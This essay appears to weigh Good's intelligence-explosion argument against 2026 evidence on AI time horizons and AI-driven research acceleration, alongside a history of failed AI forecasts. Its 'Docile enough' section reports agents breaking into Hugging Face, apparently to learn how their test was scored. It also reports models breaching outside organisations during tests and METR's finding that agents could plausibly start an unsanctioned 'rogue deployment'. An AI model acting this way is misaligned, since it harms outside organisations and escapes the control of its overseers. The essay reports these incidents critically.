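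Horizons have grown very fast, but the recent figures are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that estimates of how long they take humans were often guesses. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

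The choice of tasks matters even at shorter lengths. When METR revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for machines as they take people longer. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily reflect steady progress in ability.

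METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples of the models' weaknesses. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

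These failures fit the way companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, so it works best in subjects like coding and mathematics, where a program can check them. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because its value may not be clear for years. Benchmarks also need checkable answers, so they mostly test the skills this training improves most. A near-perfect benchmark score is good evidence that a model can do similar tasks, but weak evidence that it surpasses "all the intellectual activities" of any person.

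### "The design of machines"

Good's intelligence explosion begins with machines that design machines, so AI's contribution to AI research matters more to his argument than its contribution to a field like history. Most of the evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic published figures in *When AI builds itself* (2026) and in a post that September, and OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

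| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to Anthropic's software that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, self-reported, with its own models as raters |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents finish alone, October 2026 | 46%, up from 23% in March | OpenAI, self-reported |
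| The same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35%, up from 13% | OpenAI, self-reported |
| How much faster Anthropic staff think they work with its best internal model | About 12 times | Informal staff polls, self-reported |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The share of code that Claude writes is the measure least relevant to Good's argument, because Claude could write nearly all of Anthropic's code while people supplied all the ideas. The share of research that Claude "leads" is closer to what Good meant, but people still supervise that work, and a company's own models may not judge each other strictly.

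OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. That seems generous given its November figures. Its agents finished only about a third of their four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so they would need a lot of direction on a job lasting several days. Their success also varied by type of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

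OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable anyway. The median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, the company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. But they said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra had come mostly from people. Some who worked on the early stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said it had made important suggestions.

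An independent test in July 2026 found much the same division of labour. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the authors may have been harsh judges of other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the study directly tested research from question to result, which the companies' figures mostly do not.

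### Is the loop feeding itself?

The near-doubling in the rate of progress that METR reported is the best evidence that something like Good's process has started. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of capabilities, the company's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. The article also reports METR's caveats, including that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

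Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying that the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by exactly how much. METR takes no payment for such work, but it needs the companies' permission to do it. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that METR can be an effective check on the companies.

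Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap between staff feeling 12 times as productive and the company moving twice as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR (2026) had already said of an earlier Anthropic survey that such answers are hard to calibrate. But both figures could be right. If agents make 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and don't speed up the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. Even if the agents did their 55 per cent instantly, the company would move only about 2.2 times as fast.

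So a doubling could be the start of an intelligence explosion or close to the most that assistants can contribute. That depends on whether machines take over the remaining work, and present evidence suggests that much of it requires judgement. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

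Some of the speed-up may also have causes other than AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks much of Anthropic's recent gain came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one of the inputs.

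### "Docile enough"

Good's last invention had to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The systems of 2026 are far weaker than the machine he had in mind, but they have already gone beyond what people authorised. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests. These agents were not trying to take over the world. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, thought the agents involved were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers work done before those disclosures, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

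### Is an explosion near?

METR's report on Anthropic alarmed many people who already worried about an intelligence explosion. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that it now seems the explosion will come in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones adds that most people who fear these risks think the extreme ones are a few years away.

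Their case relies heavily on extending trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that Anthropic's figures imply Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. thezvi is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. However, a share that rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is hard to extrapolate, because the easiest work is probably automated first.

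Naam objects that the trends come from benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimated that agents complete real research tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that agents improve much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, so the gap is widening. If they improved equally fast on both, real work at OpenAI would reach the current benchmark estimate after about five doublings, or 20 months.

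This is probably the two sides' main disagreement, and the data cannot yet settle it. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If the tasks get harder each month, the success rate will understate progress. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, but a change in what people attempt is hard to correct for.

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to capability graphs. These indicators have the advantage of measuring what people pay for, but an intelligence explosion that began with unreleased models inside a laboratory might not appear in sales figures for some time.

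### What about Good's other predictions?

Good wrote in 1962 that even if machine intelligence had an upper limit, machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. This more modest prediction describes the next sixty years better than his main forecast. Without an ultraintelligent machine, search engines have made information much easier to find, and programs now place most of the orders in American shares.

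Machines now translate well, as Good expected, at least between widely spoken languages. He also predicted that people would be able to program a computer in ordinary typed language "if and only if" nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both depend on handling meaning. The two abilities did arrive together, in the same systems. A language model that can translate a letter can usually also turn a typed request into a working program. Good agreed with the linguist Margaret Masterman that translation would need a deep analysis of the problems of meaning, but nobody had to complete such an analysis, or Bar-Hillel's encyclopaedia, to build these systems.

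Good thought that most machine-made music and poetry would seem uninspired "by gifted human standards". But Porter and Machery, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), found that ordinary readers did slightly worse than chance at telling a chatbot's poems from those of famous poets, and rated the chatbot's more highly. Readers who care a lot about writing are harder to please, and thezvi wrote in November 2026 that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at writing. Good's prediction has held up so far because it was about gifted standards.

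Mass unemployment has not happened. Good expected it to come from low-grade robots controlled remotely by brains in the main machines. The first signs of trouble are in office work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 per cent below that of their peers. Selfridge, who wrote the next item in Good's anthology, suggested treating unemployment as a hard job and paying people so well for it that they would willingly give up half their pay to have a job. No government has tried that. Machines have not eliminated disease either, so they have not caused the overpopulation Good feared would result.

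The single machine under the United Nations is further away than anything else on his list. China has replaced Russia as America's main rival, and the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks about advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But several competing companies in each country own the leading systems and make money by keeping them separate.

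## Why were the dates so often wrong?

Sixteen of the main forecasts from this period have passed their deadlines, and none came true on time. Computers were far too weak to do what people expected, and quick successes on small problems led people to underestimate the remaining work. People also remember the boldest forecasts best, which makes the field's judgement look worse than it was. Some recent forecasts have been too early and others too late.

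| Forecaster | Made | Event | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Machine does well in a five-minute imitation game | About 2000 | About 2024 |
| Turing | 1950 | People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | About 2000 | Not by then |
| Turing | 1952 | Machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 at the earliest | Still open |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
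| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 1996, on a generous reading |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Critics value a computer's music | 1967 | 1997, on a generous reading |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories are about programs | 1967 | Partly, by the 1980s |
| Good | 1958 | Really useful artificial brain | About 1978 | Not by then |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | No |
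| Good | 1962 | Machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | No |
| RAND's experts | 1964 | Automatic translation | 1984 | About thirty years late |
| RAND's experts | 1964 | Machine scores over 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | 2023, on a generous reading |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | No |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | 1992 to 1997 | Not by then |
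| Minsky (he denied it) | 1970 | Machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | No |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | No |
| Michie's middle respondent | 1972 | Machine with adult human intelligence | 2022 | Not by then |

Six of these forecasts eventually came true, if we read them generously. All were 24 to 33 years late, whether the forecaster had allowed ten years, like Simon and Newell, or fifty, like Turing. The similar delays are probably a coincidence, and they don't give us a rule for correcting the other forecasts. Adding thirty years to the deadline in Simon's 1960 forecast gives 2010, when the forecast was still false. Each of the six was about a single skill, while most of the unfulfilled forecasts needed a machine that could do nearly everything.

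### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of such forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of these gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year by which AI had an even chance of arriving, he used that year. When a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or for some partial kind of AI, Armstrong used it unchanged, because both kinds of prediction were rare and there were about as many of one as the other.

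Two experts' predictions could easily be fifty years apart, but many forecasters expected the machine to arrive in 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 that they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. The forecasts Simon made in 1960 and Good made in 1958, 1962 and 1970 also fall in that range.

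One popular explanation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. Another explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the work seem relevant now, while the forecaster will probably have moved on before anyone can check. The cluster of predictions around that distance fits this explanation, but simple guessing could also produce it. Simon, who was 41 in 1957, gave his predictions only ten years, so he could expect to be alive when people checked them.

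AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. As a result, the *Life* journalist Darrach counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good appeared in both groups.

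Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. The share who expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years was 54 per cent among people working specifically on it, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. The cluster remains, but it comes mainly from the people most excited about the idea. The groups are small, so a few more predictions could easily change these percentages.

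People who expect the machine soon are presumably also more likely to publish a date, and better sorting of the collection cannot fix this. AI Impacts (2015) compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Under Armstrong's rules, a survey counts as one prediction, so Michie's poll of 67 scientists has the same weight as a single guess by Good.

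### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals from an edited version of the same collection, and 46 of them came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a circle of futurists who mostly knew each other from 1990s mailing lists, and 23 were from interviews that one man conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should read much into the patterns in the forecasts.

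He also found that the optimists mostly stopped making forecasts after the early 1970s. The collection has only three forecasts by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but it was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. In 1984 some researchers, remembering the earlier failures, warned publicly of an "AI winter" if expectations got out of hand.

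Even at the height of the optimism, some people doubted the famous forecasters. On a panel in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a cautious talk about computers and admitted he was no expert. McCarthy told him his general picture was almost completely false. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

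Claude Shannon, who was on the same panel, was closer to Pierce. He suspected that recognising patterns would need a new type of computer, in which no single part had a simple job, and that it would be very hard to invent. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser thinks that he might have believed Simon and Minsky after less than fifteen hours of reading, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than forty. He was writing in 2016, however, when hindsight made this easier to believe.

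The fame of the boldest claims can explain only part of the error. Most respondents to Michie's poll were more cautious than Simon or Good, but by Muehlhauser's exact figures, 27 per cent expected the machine within 20 years and another 32 per cent within 50, so 59 per cent chose a period that has now ended.

### A million times too slow

Turing thought computers were already fast enough, but by the late 1970s Moravec was sure that Turing was wrong. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) compared the human nervous system with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, which had cost about half a million dollars new.

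He started with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated the eye as sending a picture of a million dots, ten times a second. From the thickness of the part of the cortex that handles sight, he reckoned that the brain performs about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, on each picture. That makes 10,000 picture-sized operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one of them, so it was too slow by a factor of

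10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000

Moravec then took off a factor of about ten, because a computer can skip the parts of a picture that don't matter.

His other estimate measured computing power as the number of bits needed to specify a machine's next state, divided by the time the machine takes to reach it. In a millionth of a second, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 places in memory. Specifying this takes 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits a second. He cut that to at most ten million because different instructions often have the same result. He assumed that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. That is four million times the PDP-10's figure, but he called it a million, which is reasonable given how rough the inputs were.

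In practice the gap was bigger, because researchers shared their computers and wrote in convenient but slow programming languages, so each might get only 10,000 digits a second. Moravec was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles with a television camera, and his computer took several minutes to process each picture. Ideas that would have made it a hundred times slower still were not worth trying, even when they would almost certainly have worked better.

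Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Getting off the ground with a weak engine takes brilliant design, but "with enough power anything will fly". He added that early researchers had known their machines might be too small, but that later ones stopped saying so, partly because they thought they could do nothing about it and partly because they feared losing their funding.

Moravec then made the same kind of error. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand times the power of a PDP-10, so he expected it to buy a million times the power of a PDP-10 in ten years. He concluded that "human equivalence" would be within reach by about 1988.

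Moravec's figure for vision has held up much better than his date. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily won a contest in recognising objects in photographs, and it quickly changed image recognition. It was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, each able to do about 1.5 trillion operations a second. Moravec allowed the PDP-10 a million instructions a second, so 1.6 million of them would have managed 1.6 trillion, about the same as one of those cards.

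The match is partly luck, and computing power was not the only thing missing. A supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico passed a trillion operations a second at the end of 1996, and nobody got it to recognise objects in images. AlexNet also needed over a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected in 1996. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish problems that can be solved with enough work and money from those that need a new idea, and point out that people can predict only the first kind at all well. Forecasters who rely on hardware assume that no new idea is needed, and they rarely defend that assumption.

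Moravec's argument works well for skills like chess and seeing, which machines mastered once they had enormously more computing power. It explains less well why machines still can't do all the work a person can. A single AI chip now does hundreds of times as many operations a second as a million PDP-10s. Perhaps Moravec set the brain's power too low, since he counted neurons but not the thousands of connections each one has; if not, machines lack something other than computing power.

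### The easy part first

The other technical explanation is that forecasters judged how far they had to go by their early progress, as Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus complained at the time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined how well-informed people came to do this. One of their cases is the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, in which McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester planned a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Ten men would spend two months working out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The four expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these.

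Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The four men behind it had built machines or worked out the theory behind them, and their plan divided the problem into sensible parts. They had often come to understand complicated things by starting with simple models. Computers could also already do arithmetic that only highly trained people could do, so understanding an ordinary sentence must have seemed easy by comparison. It turned out to be much harder. Moravec found in 1978 that the most disappointing results were likewise in things people do without effort, such as seeing, hearing and using common sense.

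Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal "very wrong", which seems harsh. Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist to the workshop, and it was surely a significant advance on one of the four problems. The proposal's fault was its tone, which suggested that a summer's work would bring substantial progress on all of them.

Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, predicted the next decade better than these experts did. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a warning that qualifications don't show which forecaster is reliable. But Dreyfus is famous partly because he was right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, also attacked the field, in a 1961 book that relied heavily on Gödel's theorem. Muehlhauser found it so unconvincing that he stopped after four chapters.

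Armstrong and colleagues also explain why experience did not help people predicting AI. Weather forecasters gradually improve because they learn the next day whether they were right, but someone who predicts a thinking machine in twenty years must wait twenty years to check that one prediction.

### Vague claims and grant money

Many old forecasts are too vague to score, a problem that Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes in long-range forecasts generally. Vagueness explains little about why the dates were early, because a vague forecast is easier to interpret as correct. But it does make the size of the error depend on how the reader interprets the forecast, as with Simon's prediction about music.

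The need for money probably encouraged exaggeration, at least in the United States. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Muehlhauser quotes this, and it fits Moravec's remark about computers that were too small. But the need for money can't be the main cause, because Turing and Good also gave dates that were too early. Turing was not asking for a grant when he spoke on the radio, and Good did not expect anyone to pay for his machine.

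### Are forecasters still too early?

In the 2020s, many careful forecasters have been too slow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, some of them experts in the subject and some "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier contests. Among the questions were how well AI systems would score on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when one would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The real scores were much higher than most of them expected, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had put on what actually happened:

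| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

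A 2016 survey of AI researchers shows a similar split within AI. According to AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, machines learned to write text and code faster than the researchers expected, but progressed more slowly than expected in robotics and playing games. Equipment that has to work in the physical world seems to arrive later than people hope, which was also Simon's problem.

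The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a regular panel of experts. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent by the end of 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

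Forecasting may be another example. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. By July 2026 the institute was claiming, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several models had probably matched them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with people's performance two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

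Some recent forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later graded the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025, and judged that the progress they could measure had run at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted to be two years away would take three. Such delays are tiny compared with Simon's, though the dates for the scenario's biggest claims had not yet arrived.

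Others revised their forecasts, perhaps too far. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) pushed back its expected date for fully automated AI research because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that its author had thought plausible. Within months, Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI again. The *AI 2027* team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier. These forecasters revise their dates several times a year, which none of the early forecasters did, and have moved them both earlier and later.

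### What the old failures can tell a forecaster now

Someone who hears a confident date for superintelligence could reasonably begin with the early record. A simple rule, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is about

1 / (*n* + 2)

With 16 failures, the chance of success is one in 18. But the 16 were not independent. Simon and Newell made four in one talk, Good made four that were versions of one opinion, and all the forecasters were looking at the same few programs. If we count each person or group once, there are about six failures and the chance is one in eight. Either chance is low enough to justify doubting a particular date, but too high to ignore.

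This calculation also assumes that today's forecasters are like those of 1960. Early forecasters had a handful of programs and their own intuition, while today's have years of measurements. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend. But the measurements mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, so a forecaster who extends them to all mental work could repeat the early forecasters' mistake.

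The failure of early forecasts doesn't show whether a human-level machine is close. Any forecast that names a date before the first one arrives will fail, so these forecasts would have failed whether the machine was five years away or fifty. The record is more useful for comparing claims, since forecasts of a single skill came true after a few decades and forecasts of a machine that could do everything did not. It therefore makes sense to doubt the second kind more.

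In the summer of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about general AI again, using a demanding definition that required AI to be better than nine in ten professionals at every job that is mainly not physical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that general AI arrives this century. Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, within the range where Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions cluster. The experts may have sound reasons for choosing 2050, but Good's estimate in 1970 was also 24 years away.
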